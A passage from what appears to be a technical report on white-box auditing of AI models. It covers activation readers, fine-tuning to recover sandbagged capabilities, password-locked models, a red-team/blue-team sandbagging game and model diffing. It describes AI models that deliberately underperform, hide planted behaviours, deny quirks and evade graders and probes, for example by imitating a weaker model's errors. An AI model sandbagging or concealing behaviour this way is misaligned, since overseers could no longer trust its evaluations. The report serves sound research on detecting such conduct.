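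NLA descriptions contain many false statements, and their rate stays roughly level during training. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA for Opus 4.6 named a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were right more often than specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens. They could establish this only for claims about the text, which can be checked against the text itself. Claims about the target model's reasoning may be just as unreliable, and nobody can compare them directly with that reasoning.

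Oracles also invent things. When the team turned their verbalizers into oracles, simply rewording a question changed scores by up to 10%. One oracle, asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, confidently gave an explanation about memorable brand names. Jakkli and colleagues found that about half of the free-text answers from existing oracles were too vague to check. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) attributes this partly to training questions whose answers are often hard to retrieve from the activations, which teaches an oracle to guess. Better conversational examples raised its score only from 0.244 to 0.310, on a scale where 0 is chance.

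An inspector could tolerate frequent errors if it could tell which answers to trust. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested whether this is possible with four oracles playing the secret-word game. The oracles either answered freely or chose from a list of 20 words. The last three columns below show how well three measures of confidence separate correct answers from wrong ones.

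| Oracle | Correct, free answer | Correct, from list | AUROC, stated number | AUROC, agreement over 20 tries | AUROC, choice from list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The numerical confidence an oracle states is useless. The oracle for Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time. Having the oracle choose from a list works best, because its free answer is often a generic word such as "secret" or "password", even when it would rank the right word above the other 19 on a list of 20. An inspector that suspects one of 20 politicians could use such a list. An inspector without a list has to repeat its question and see how often the answer is the same. Torrielli and colleagues call the case without a list the hardest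 and the most important for auditing.

The choice of layer can matter even more. In a separate comparison on Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy was 41% with activations from three quarters of the way through the model and 6% with those from halfway. An inspector can find the right layer only by practising on similar models whose secrets it already knows.

### Rebuilding an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that the FVE is a poor check on an NLA's descriptions, because a description can score well by identifying an activation without explaining what it does. Suppose an NLA describes an activation as responding to words like "sorry", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part to find the right activation. If so, replacing the second part with a false account of the model's purpose would hardly affect the score.

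*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. The method's descriptions could be used to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. Chalnev didn't take the 95.7% figure as evidence that the descriptions were good.

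Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much reconstruction depends on the individual claims in a description. He took a published NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B, replaced one specific claim at a time with a false one, and checked whether the reconstructed activation got worse. The original descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the reconstruction depended on only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The 2% is a lower bound because the test isn't very sensitive. In a control, the same kind of score picked out a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the test on claims missed as much, the true share would be about 7%. A high reconstruction score is therefore not evidence that the other claims are true, although they may be.

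Dingeto found another failure in a small artificial setting where he knew every fact. In all five runs with standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which false words conveyed something other than their ordinary meaning. A separately trained reconstructor made little use of the coded words but still relied on the true claims. Auditors can therefore test for codes, but they have to train a second reconstructor to do it.

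Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of codes in the NLAs for Claude. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering them or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly. These changes would break a code that depended on phrasing, but they might well miss one that used a false name to stand for something else, because the name would stay the same in translation.

A more direct way to test a description is to edit it and see whether the target's behaviour changes accordingly. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's descriptions suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, reconstructed activations from the original and edited versions, and added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended the line with a word that fitted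 the edit. Šekrst and Geld accept such results as evidence, but point out that the evidence comes from the intervention rather than from the reconstruction score. An inspector with white-box access can run the same test, provided the suspected motive has a visible effect in situations the inspector can set up.

Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, adds simple classifiers during the target's training so that chosen facts stay easy to read from its activations. In the artificial setting, new verbalizers then stated those facts correctly and the codes disappeared. On a small pretrained model with 160 million parameters, verbalizers stated the chosen content correctly only 44–46% of the time, up from almost never. A probe was more useful there, separating true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.96. A treaty could require developers to train models this way, but someone would have to choose the facts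 in advance, and a developer hiding a secret loyalty would have to cooperate.

### When longer training makes a reader worse

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, followed 12 training runs of NLAs for Qwen3-8B. Every score they tracked rose sharply over the first 100 of 500 steps. After that, the NLAs kept getting better at revealing secret words but got worse at naming the method behind an answer to a maths problem and at indicating when a passage of prose was written, even though reconstruction was still improving. The likely reason is that a description has limited room, so details that help to rebuild the activation replace details that are more useful to an auditor. An auditor therefore can't use the reconstruction score (FVE) to decide when to stop training, and needs tests with known answers.

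They tried several improvements:

- Giving the verbalizer activations from 28 layers instead of one made it more sensitive to concepts that are clearest in early layers.
- Adding a weighted summary of earlier positions in the text helped it to date prose.
- Rewarding true claims and penalising false ones for the last 50 steps made checkable claims substantially more accurate.
- Training on averages over up to 256 tokens made long transcripts cheaper to cover.

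Applying the reward for truth throughout training backfired. An ordinary NLA described an announcement about Korean classes by inventing a club at a named university. The one trained for truth from the start described an "academic event or presentation" that probably took place at a university, which is safe but not very useful. Averaging helped to reveal when Qwen had made up a result, because the signs of this extended over the whole invented passage, but it hid secret words, which were clearest at a single token.

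In these experiments, models far more capable than Qwen3-8B wrote the warm-start descriptions and judged the claims. An inspector of a frontier model would not have a far more capable model to use, but may not need one, because both jobs mainly involve reading ordinary text. Opus 4.5 was good enough to write the warm-start descriptions for its successor.

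## Using gradients and fine-tuning to draw out hidden capabilities

An auditor who reads a target's activations has to interpret them and decide whether to trust the tool that describes them. White-box access also lets the auditor change the model and observe what it then does. This is most useful for finding capabilities the target does not show. Suppose an auditor asks a target to find the flaws in 100 programs, and it finds 20. The target may be unable to do better, or it may be sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability). If a brief training run raises the score to 70, sandbagging becomes much more likely.

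### Search in place of guesswork

An auditor who can only ask a model questions can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, point out that there are vastly more possible 20-token texts than particles in the known universe. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ such texts.

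Gradients give the search a direction. Let f be a score that the auditor wants to raise, such as the probability of a correct answer. Let v be a list of numbers that f depends on, which can be the numbers that represent the input, the activations at some layer or the weights. For a small change δ,

f(v + δ) ≈ f(v) + ∇f · δ

A small change of length ε raises f the most, by about ε‖∇f‖, when it points along the gradient ∇f. Without gradients, the auditor would have to find this change by nudging each number separately and rerunning the model, which takes 4,096 runs for an activation with 4,096 numbers. Computing the gradient takes roughly as much work as three runs. A computer can then make the change, recalculate the gradient and repeat.

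The auditor still has to define f, which in a test of ability means supplying questions with known answers. (Gradients can also show which parts of an input most affected a decision, a use that Zhong and colleagues tested in *Pando*.)

Searching over inputs has two weaknesses. Text consists of whole tokens, so the auditor can't take arbitrarily small steps, and the gradient's direction may not lead to any real text. Gradients are also useless if the model responds only to an exact password, because near misses leave f unchanged. Changing the activations or weights instead avoids both problems.

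Che and colleagues compared these kinds of search on versions of Llama-3-8B that they had trained, using eight "unlearning" methods, to lose biology knowledge that could be misused. They then tried five ways of searching for an input that would reveal the knowledge, two of them guided by gradients, and six ways of altering the activations or weights. The table gives the share of correct answers for four of the unlearning methods on a multiple-choice test where guessing scores about 0.25.

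| Unlearning method | Before any search | Best search over inputs | Best change to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| Erasure of language memory | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Random misdirection | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

An auditor who searched only for inputs that draw out the knowledge would have concluded that it was nearly gone. Fine-tuning was especially good at bringing it back, and could undo the unlearning within 16 training steps. The one unlearning method that resisted fine-tuning, tamper attack resistance, had left the model barely able to write fluently.

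Fine-tuning also recovered more hidden capability than the best input search in these experiments. Che and colleagues therefore suggest that auditors use it to estimate cautiously what an undiscovered prompt might achieve. This estimate relies on comparisons with today's input searches, and a better search could exceed it.

### Recovery or new learning

Some of this fine-tuning used biology papers, so it could in principle have taught the models the knowledge again. An auditor who uses fine-tuning to test whether a model is concealing knowledge has to rule out this possibility.

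*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so without supplying the skill itself. For example, the prompt may tell the model to imitate a professional translator, but it may not include a French–English dictionary. Similarly, training is good evidence of a hidden skill only if it was too slight to teach the skill.

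An auditor can check whether fine-tuning recovered a hidden capability or taught a new one. One worked solution is too little to teach a model to program, so a large gain from one solution suggests the model already knew how. The test questions should differ from the demonstrations, or the model may repeat what it memorised. The auditor can also give the same training to a control model that is known to be honest, and see whether the target gains more.

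The control is a weak point for an outmatched auditor because every model the auditor trusts is less capable than the target. A more capable model may learn faster from the same demonstration, so an honest target's quick learning could be mistaken for the recovery of a hidden capability.

The states have to tell the two explanations apart if they want to know whether the developer broke a promise not to conceal anything. They don't have to if they only want to know what the model could do after someone fine-tunes it, because the answer is the same under either explanation.

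### How few demonstrations, and how weak

To study the test, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they can verify. Greenblatt and colleagues made "password-locked" models, which they fine-tuned to answer well when a password appeared in the prompt and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. In the coding experiment, for example, a seven-billion-parameter model learned to imitate the poor answers of a one-billion-parameter model. The researchers then tried to restore the ability without the password, using the model's score with the password as the target.

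For tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, if the model trained on it many times. Multiple-choice exam questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a full solution carries more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise. Training on one category of maths problems unlocked the others, and training on one subject could restore abilities in subjects locked with different passwords. Demonstrations from a subject that the researchers hadn't locked were much less effective.

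The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When a weaker model, Llama-7B, wrote them, the locked models outperformed it but often stayed far below their full ability, however many demonstrations they received. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3 for dangerous skills, because those tests used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

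An auditor who can't write demonstrations may still be able to recognise a good answer, and can then use reinforcement learning with a grader's marks as the reward. In one version, the locked model produced 640 answers in each of 50 rounds, or 32,000 answers to grade, and trained on the best 64 from each round. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in explaining errors in code. It worked less well in maths, because the locked model was imitating a model so poor at maths that it rarely produced a correct solution. If a model answers correctly once in 10,000 attempts, a round of 640 has only about a 6% chance of containing a correct answer.

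A model that consistently withholds an ability can therefore defeat a grader. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models whose ability stayed hidden through reinforcement learning but returned quickly after training on demonstrations.

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues used circuit breaking to try to make hidden abilities harder to reach. Circuit breaking trains a model's internal representations, as well as its answers, to differ when the password is absent. According to *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuning could still bring out the abilities in these models, but pushing the activations in a chosen direction did not.

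*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses the same two kinds of locked model to test a method that needs no demonstrations. The method looks for attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, that behave differently when the model withholds its ability than when it is more forthcoming. An auditor doesn't have the password that would produce a fully honest answer, so the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer instead, which restores part of the ability without training.

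### The sandbagging game

Everyone who tried to unlock these models knew that they were hiding something. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, removed that advantage by having two teams compete. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, some of which were sandbaggers, and chose the tests. A blue team of the same size had to estimate how likely each model was to be sandbagging, and on which tests. To win, the blue team had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every honest model, and support its accusations with evidence that a referee found clear.

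The blue team could compare the models with Llama-3.1-8B, which it knew to be honest. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and apply probes. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also fine-tune the models, using up to 16 demonstrations per test from a version of Claude Opus. The percentages are the blue team's overall estimates of how likely each model was to be sandbagging.

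| Model | What the red team had made | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | A 70-billion-parameter sandbagger that imitates Llama-3.1-8B on many kinds of task | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | A 70-billion-parameter sandbagger that withholds only on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | An honest model that overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | An honest model that sometimes switches languages | 91% | 49% |
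| Yew | A copy of Llama-3.1-8B, padded with layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

The blue team was right about one model in the first phase and two in the second.

When the blue team questioned Cedar, it found nothing suspicious and wrote that Cedar was the only model that should be deployed. The red team had trained Cedar to match the weaker model's probabilities for each next token, so its mistakes looked like those of an honest, weaker model. The blue team also tried 16 system prompts, including Bible verses and instructions to do badly, hoping that a sandbagger would improve more than an honest model. Cedar improved less than Yew, and some irrelevant prompts helped honest models as much as serious prompts did.

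Many of the false alarms came from expecting too much of the models. Yew looked like a large model but performed like a small one, so the team found even its ordinary mistakes suspicious. When Baobab scored 49.9% on hard science questions, an AI agent comparing transcripts thought the model might have adjusted its score to avoid attention.

Probes for deception did better. They gave Cedar high scores on many tests, and later checks with the password confirmed that the scores fell when Cedar stopped sandbagging. But double negatives also raised the scores, as the red team had hoped, which produced false alarms on Baobab. Maple's scores looked high only because the team had compared them with a small set of ordinary conversations, and they no longer did when the team used a larger set. On Oak, the scores didn't rise when the team told the model to sandbag, so the team rightly ignored them.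 The team didn't trust the probes enough to act on the correct result for Cedar.

In the second phase, the team repeatedly trained the target on one transcript of Claude solving a problem that the target had struggled with, and measured the target's score on the whole test. Cedar's scores rose steeply, and they rose most where it had been holding back most. Training on one task often improved its results on others.

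Oak was harder to catch because it hid its ability on only one kind of task. The blue team trained it on other tasks, saw no improvement on the hacking puzzles and became less suspicious of it. After the game, the researchers found that one demonstration of a hacking puzzle would have raised Oak's score on the puzzles by 35 percentage points, but the blue team had run out of time to try it.

More time would not have removed every false alarm. One demonstration raised Baobab's score on the science questions by 10 points, and the honest reference model gained as much on a set of reasoning tasks. At tic-tac-toe, most models' scores rose to almost 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by repeating the demonstrated moves. Even Oak's gain of 35 points would have been misleading, because the password improved its score by only 13 points, so training had added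 something beyond what Oak was withholding.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect. An auditor worried about a dangerous skill can train the target on the relevant test and act on the higher score, without determining why the first score was low. The researchers add that abilities may be easier to draw out of password-locked models than out of models that sandbag in pursuit of a goal.

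The blue team did not face the capability gap that an outmatched inspector would, because its targets were open models that struggled with problems Claude could solve. The team was still fooled when it relied on questioning, and its success with Cedar depended on demonstrations from a model stronger than the target. An inspector a generation behind its target wouldn't have such a model.

### Adding noise to the weights

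Auditors can also add random noise to the target's weights, which requires a test with an answer key but no demonstrations. If sandbagging depends on a delicate mechanism on top of the underlying skill, a little noise might disrupt the mechanism before it damages the skill. The model's score would then rise, whereas noise should only lower the score of a model that isn't sandbagging.

Earlier experiments had supported this idea, and Taylor and colleagues tried it after their game. They measured the improvement ratio:

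ξ = (best accuracy at any noise level) / (accuracy without noise)

On average, ξ was 1.09 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where it wasn't. The difference was statistically significant but too inconsistent to identify a sandbagger. In models that had only been instructed to sandbag, the ratio was typically about 2.

Choosing the best of many measurements also inflates the ratio. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% and chance moves each measurement by about 5 points. The best of ten measurements would average about 58%, which gives a ratio of about 1.15 even if the noise has no effect on the model. An auditor has to run an honest model through the same procedure to know what ratio to expect, and a suitable honest model may not exist.

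Jang and colleagues saw a clearer rise in a locked coding model. But they added noise only to an adapter, not to the original weights, and an inspector who receives a finished model may have no such adapter.

### A supervisor weaker than the target

What can an inspector do if it can't produce demonstrations at the target's level? Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied a version of this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They fine-tuned strong models on labels from weaker ones and measured how much of the gap between the two the training closed:

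recovered share = (S_weak labels − W) / (S_correct labels − W)

W is the weak model's score, and the two S terms are the strong model's scores after training on each kind of label. Mallen and colleagues scored their easy-to-hard probes similarly.

The strong models generally outperformed their weak supervisors, but simple training on weak labels left much of their ability unused. The researchers then added a training term that encouraged the strong model to keep its own confident answers when they conflicted with the labels. With this term and labels from a GPT-2-level model, GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks, which was far better than its supervisor's but still short of what GPT-4 could do.

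*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) gives a mathematical account of why training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels can work. In this account, the labels direct the strong model towards a feature it learned in its original training, so they don't have to teach the task. The strong model also keeps knowledge about other tasks that the supervisor never had.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves bounds on the strong model's errors and traces the main limits to the weak model's quality and the training objective. It also shows that, under certain assumptions, the strong model beats its supervisor by at least the amount by which they disagree:

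error(strong) ≤ error(weak) − disagreement(strong, weak)

An inspector could measure the disagreement without knowing any correct answers. If its own error were 0.30 and the disagreement were 0.10, the target's error would be at most 0.20. But the inspector would have to know that the assumptions held, and a target that disagreed on purpose might well violate them.

Both papers also warn against training for too long, because the strong model begins to copy its supervisor's mistakes. An auditor who has correct answers to check against can see when this starts and stop training, but an auditor less capable than the model may not have those answers.

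These results concern models that have no reason to underperform on purpose. A sandbagger that imitates a weak model may already agree with a weak supervisor's labels, in which case training on them teaches it little. Greenblatt and colleagues tested the extreme case by training locked models on answers from the same weak model the locked models had learned to imitate. Correctness still rose slightly on two of the four tasks, which surprised the researchers.

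The most encouraging result for a weak inspector comes from training a strong model on a weaker model's best solutions. Jang and colleagues had a model with four billion parameters solve coding problems, then used its high-scoring solutions to train a locked model with 14 billion parameters. The locked model had passed about 20% of test cases when it detected an evaluation and about 65% otherwise. After about 100 training steps, it did as well in evaluations as elsewhere. The method required access to the larger model's weights and a reliable way to identify the smaller model's good solutions. Programmers can write tests to do this for code, but it would be much harder to grade a research plan, or a verdict on whether a complicated program contains a deliberate flaw.

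### What the auditor has to supply

As with the labels for probes, experts from both states could prepare demonstrations and answer keys before an inspection. They would have to keep the demonstrations and keys secret so that a developer couldn't train its model to resist those examples. One or a few good demonstrations per test can be enough. But because Oak's sandbagging is narrow, the inspector needs demonstrations for each skill it wants to check, and nobody can write them for a skill that no expert has.

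The inspector also needs enough computing power to train the target, often many times. De facto white-box access is sufficient for this, but the developer has to permit changes to a copy of the model. Both sides also need a way to secure or delete the copy afterwards, because the test may have made a dangerous skill easier to use.

Training can also mislead the auditor. Taylor and colleagues warn that demonstrations from another model could disrupt the target's style of reasoning, which might lower its score and hide the ability further. A target that detects it is being trained might also perform well on the demonstrated tasks, where the auditor can easily verify the answers, and keep underperforming on the rest.

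## Comparing checkpoints and versions of a model

An auditor less capable than the target model rarely has an honest model as capable as the target to compare it with, but can sometimes use an earlier version of the target instead. The earlier version has most of the same knowledge, so any differences between the two must come from the training in between.

Researchers call the study of differences between versions of a model "model diffing." *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares it to version control, where a programmer reviews the lines that changed instead of rereading the whole program. The paper suggests that model diffing could have caught the overly sycophantic April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o before its release.

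### What the subtraction removes

Suppose a layer's activation had only four numbers, and an auditor ran the same text through a model before and after fine-tuning:

before: h = (2.0, −1.0, 0.5, 3.0)

after: h′ = (2.1, −1.0, 1.7, 2.9)

difference: δ = h′ − h = (0.1, 0, 1.2, −0.1)

An auditor who has only h′ must explain all four numbers, including the largest, 2.9, which was there before the fine-tuning. In δ, only the third number stands out. It stands out more when δ is averaged over thousands of texts, because changes that vary from text to text mostly cancel while a constant change remains.

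Because fine-tuning usually takes far less compute than the original training, Minder, Dumas and colleagues expect its effects to be limited in scope and easier to interpret than a whole model (*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, 2025). Comparing versions also gives the auditor a baseline for what is normal, which could have prevented some of the blue team's false alarms in the sandbagging game.

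But subtraction removes everything the two versions share, including a hidden loyalty if both have it. The auditor also has to decide which changes matter, since most changes from fine-tuning are harmless.

### Traces on unrelated text

The simplest white-box method works with activations on text that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) calls it the activation difference lens:

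1. The researchers run the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 web texts and record the middle-layer activations for the first five tokens of each.
2. They calculate δ for each text and average it over all the texts, separately for each of the five positions.
3. They insert the average into a prompt whose pattern is to repeat each token, which leads the model to name whatever the inserted vector represents. This gives a ranked list of words.
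4. They also add the average to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers 20 unrelated requests, as strongly as they can without making the text incoherent.

For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the list included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the researchers added the average difference and asked the model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it promoted high-growth stocks.

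The team tested the lens on 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts, some gave harmful advice, some hid a secret word, and one expressed a love of cats. GPT-5 acted as the auditor, with or without the lens's results, and could send a limited number of further prompts to both versions of the model. Another model, which was given the right answer, graded GPT-5's conclusions.

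| GPT-5's evidence | Further prompts | Found the broad aim | Gave a detailed account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Lens results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The lens therefore helped more than 50 extra prompts did. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro made no clear difference to the grades, and the lens made an even larger difference with a weaker auditor. This suggests that the lens did much of the interpreting, which is what an auditor less capable than its target needs. However, all the auditors were far more capable than the models they examined, so the experiment doesn't show how an auditor would do against a stronger target.

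### Dictionaries for two models

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. It describes the activations of both with a single list of features, but gives each feature a separate direction in each model:

ĥ_old = Σ_j f_j · d_j(old) + b_old

ĥ_new = Σ_j f_j · d_j(new) + b_new

Here f_j is how active feature j is on the text, and the two b terms are learned offsets. If only the new model uses a feature, d_j(old) should shrink to zero. Researchers measure this with a ratio:

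r_j = ½ · (1 + (‖d_j(new)‖ − ‖d_j(old)‖) / max(‖d_j(new)‖, ‖d_j(old)‖))

A value of 1 means only the new model uses the feature, 0.5 means both models use it equally, and 0 means only the old model uses it. An auditor can start with the features near 1 and ignore most of the dictionary.

Minder and colleagues found that the original design often gives the wrong answer. Its training penalises the length of each direction, so d_j(old) can shrink to zero even though the old model represents the concept weakly. The crosscoder can also use separate features for the same concept in the old and new models, because the penalty is no higher than for a shared feature. In both cases, the auditor would wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had introduced the concept. In a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 features that seemed exclusive to the chat version had one of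 these faults. A crosscoder that keeps only the strongest features, as the SAEs with a TopK step do, largely avoided them. Its chat-only features included ones for false information, personal questions and several reasons for refusing a request.

A missed difference is worse for an inspector than a false alarm. Crosscoders also tend to miss differences, because their training favours features that help to reconstruct both models. Jiralerspong and Bricken counter this by reserving some features for each model alone. On artificial data, this recovered more of the true differences but also produced more false ones.

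They then compared models with different architectures from different developers. Their crosscoder found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and one for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Adjusting the first feature increased or decreased Qwen's censorship of sensitive topics. The crosscoder found these features without being set up to look for political loyalties, which is close to what the two states want from their inspector.

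The states could use such a method to compare a rival's new model with an older one they trust. But the two would differ in many harmless ways, including every skill the older model lacks. The dictionary for Qwen and Llama had 131,072 features, and an auditor who had to read even 5% of them would read about 6,500. These loyalties were also open, and an auditor could have found them by asking about politics.

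### The difference in the weights

An auditor can also subtract the weights, without running any text. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits the resulting matrix into simple pieces, the strongest first:

ΔW = W_new − W_old = σ₁p₁q₁ᵀ + σ₂p₂q₂ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one direction in the layer's input, q, and adds to one direction in its output, p, with strength σ. The stable rank measures how concentrated the change is:

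stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

If a matrix's stable rank is 1.5, the first piece accounts for two thirds of the total squared strength. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* reports that most of the matrices for a fine-tuned model from *AuditBench* had stable ranks between 1 and 2. The post describes a method of keeping only the first piece of each matrix, adding it to the original weights and asking the resulting model about its own quirks.

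One AuditBench model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When asked to confess a quirk, it said it sometimes hedged too much. After the truncation, it said it might be overly agreeable with users who had certain professional affiliations. The post's explanation is that the strongest piece contains the planted behaviour and the weaker ones contain the training to deny it, but this is unverified.

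*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, an ICML 2026 paper, reports that truncation substantially outperforms earlier methods on models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but is hardly better than the baseline on models that learned from example conversations. The post gives success rates of 85–98% for the first group and 18–38% for the second. The test was fairly lenient, because GPT-5 read the answers to 15 prompts and could name ten possible quirks, only one of which had to be right.

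A difference in self-knowledge probably explains the gap between the groups, since removing the denial can't help much if a model is unable to describe what it does. Before denial training, the document-trained models confessed 59% of the time and the conversation-trained models 10.5%.

Truncation also did badly on a model with many planted behaviours, which exploited 52 biases in the systems that grade AI answers. With one piece per matrix, GPT-5 identified none of the 52. With three pieces, it identified three biases and began to suspect the grading systems. The AuditBench models have changes only in small adapters, and the method may not work after training that changes all the weights.

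The ICML paper's second method, adversarial decoding, doesn't use the weights. It compares the scores that the target and a reference model give to each possible next token and exaggerates the difference, which brings up words that the target would almost never write. It matched the results of truncation, so on this benchmark access to token scores was about as useful as access to the weights. It even worked without the original model, when the reference was a model with a prompt about safety. The paper calls the method black-box, but Casper and colleagues would call it grey-box because it needs token scores.

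### Putting a difference into words

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) learns to describe single activations, so it might fail on the difference between two. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested this with analogies such as "king − man + woman", where the answer should be "queen". They combined the activations for the three words and gave the result to an NLA. Its descriptions named the answer 80–87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. An NLA can therefore describe a combination of activations that was not in its training data.

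They then compared four ways to find out what had changed in versions of Qwen2.5-7B that gave harmful advice. In each case, an AI agent drew the conclusions, which were graded from 1 to 5. Only the questioning agent could send prompts to the models, and it was limited to five prompts.

| Model's training | Activation difference lens | Activation oracle | NLA | Questioning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
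| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The lens did best on average, even though it needs no trained reader. The NLA's descriptions tended to begin with remarks on format, such as "blog-style article tone", and to mention the subject only in passing. The agent mistook the repeated remarks on format for the main finding, and a weak inspector could easily do the same.

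Comparing checkpoints or versions of a model might let an inspector detect a change without finding the prompt that triggers it. In these models, a token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the activations for the system prompt don't depend on what the user writes later. In another set of models, the secret words were often easiest to recover from those activations or from the ones at the markers around the system prompt.

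Blasi Núñez and colleagues confirmed that an NLA usually still works after the model is lightly fine-tuned, but the one for Qwen was useless on Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens. Extra training on activation differences raised the share of descriptions that named the secret word from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen, when tested on words that were not in that training. For Gemma-3-12B, the share rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

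Another approach is to have the fine-tuned model describe how it has changed. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences* (2025) trains an adapter on artificial weight differences with known effects. With the adapter attached, a compatible fine-tuned model can report a hidden behaviour or summarise what it has learned. These descriptions raise the same problem of trust as an NLA's.

### Comparing answers only

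An auditor can also compare two models without access to their weights or activations. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, sent 1,000 real user requests to both models in a pair. In one method, a language model noted how the two answers to each request differed, and software grouped the notes into general hypotheses. The other method passed the answers through a separate model with an SAE and looked for features that were active more often for one of the two models. The two methods were about equally accurate on new requests, but the language model gave more useful descriptions. For example, it reported "uses tables" where the SAE method identified the characters used to draw them.

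Neither method looked inside the models being compared, so the paper does not show that simple questioning competes with inside access, though its title could suggest this. Even without inside access, both methods discovered that a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice, although this hypothesis applied to only 3.4% of the test requests.

That figure also helps explain why the questioning agents did so badly in the experiments with the lens. If a behaviour appears on 3.4% of requests, five random requests have about a 16% chance of revealing it, 50 have about an 82% chance, and 1,000 will almost certainly reveal it. The agents could choose their prompts, which should have improved their chances, but a questioning auditor with a larger budget would probably have come closer to matching the lens.

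Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an AI agent that chooses its own prompts and compares two models' answers. The agent was almost always better at finding subtle changes than a similar agent with access to only one model. One such change was Python code with two-space indents where the model normally used four. The single-model agent had no way to know what was normal. In one test, it reported that the model kept calling cats and dogs Barnaby, which may well have been true but wasn't the change the researchers had made.

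Comparing answers can miss an assumption that a model doesn't state. Both teams tried their methods on a version of Gemma-2-9B that assumes its user is a woman, and neither found the assumption. They found only that its answers were shorter and less careful, which was a side effect of the fine-tuning. Kempf and colleagues checked afterwards and found that the model had never stated the assumption in its answers to their requests. They think access to the model's internals might have revealed it, but they didn't test this.

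### Whether the test models are too easy to read

The activation difference lens works best on models fine-tuned on a single subject. If every training example is about baking, the model can reduce its errors by always representing baking, even when the text is about something else. *Narrow Finetuning* tests this explanation by replacing the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lies along δ with the original model's. With this change, the models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two of the three got better at predicting ordinary text. The trace therefore looks like a form of overfitting.

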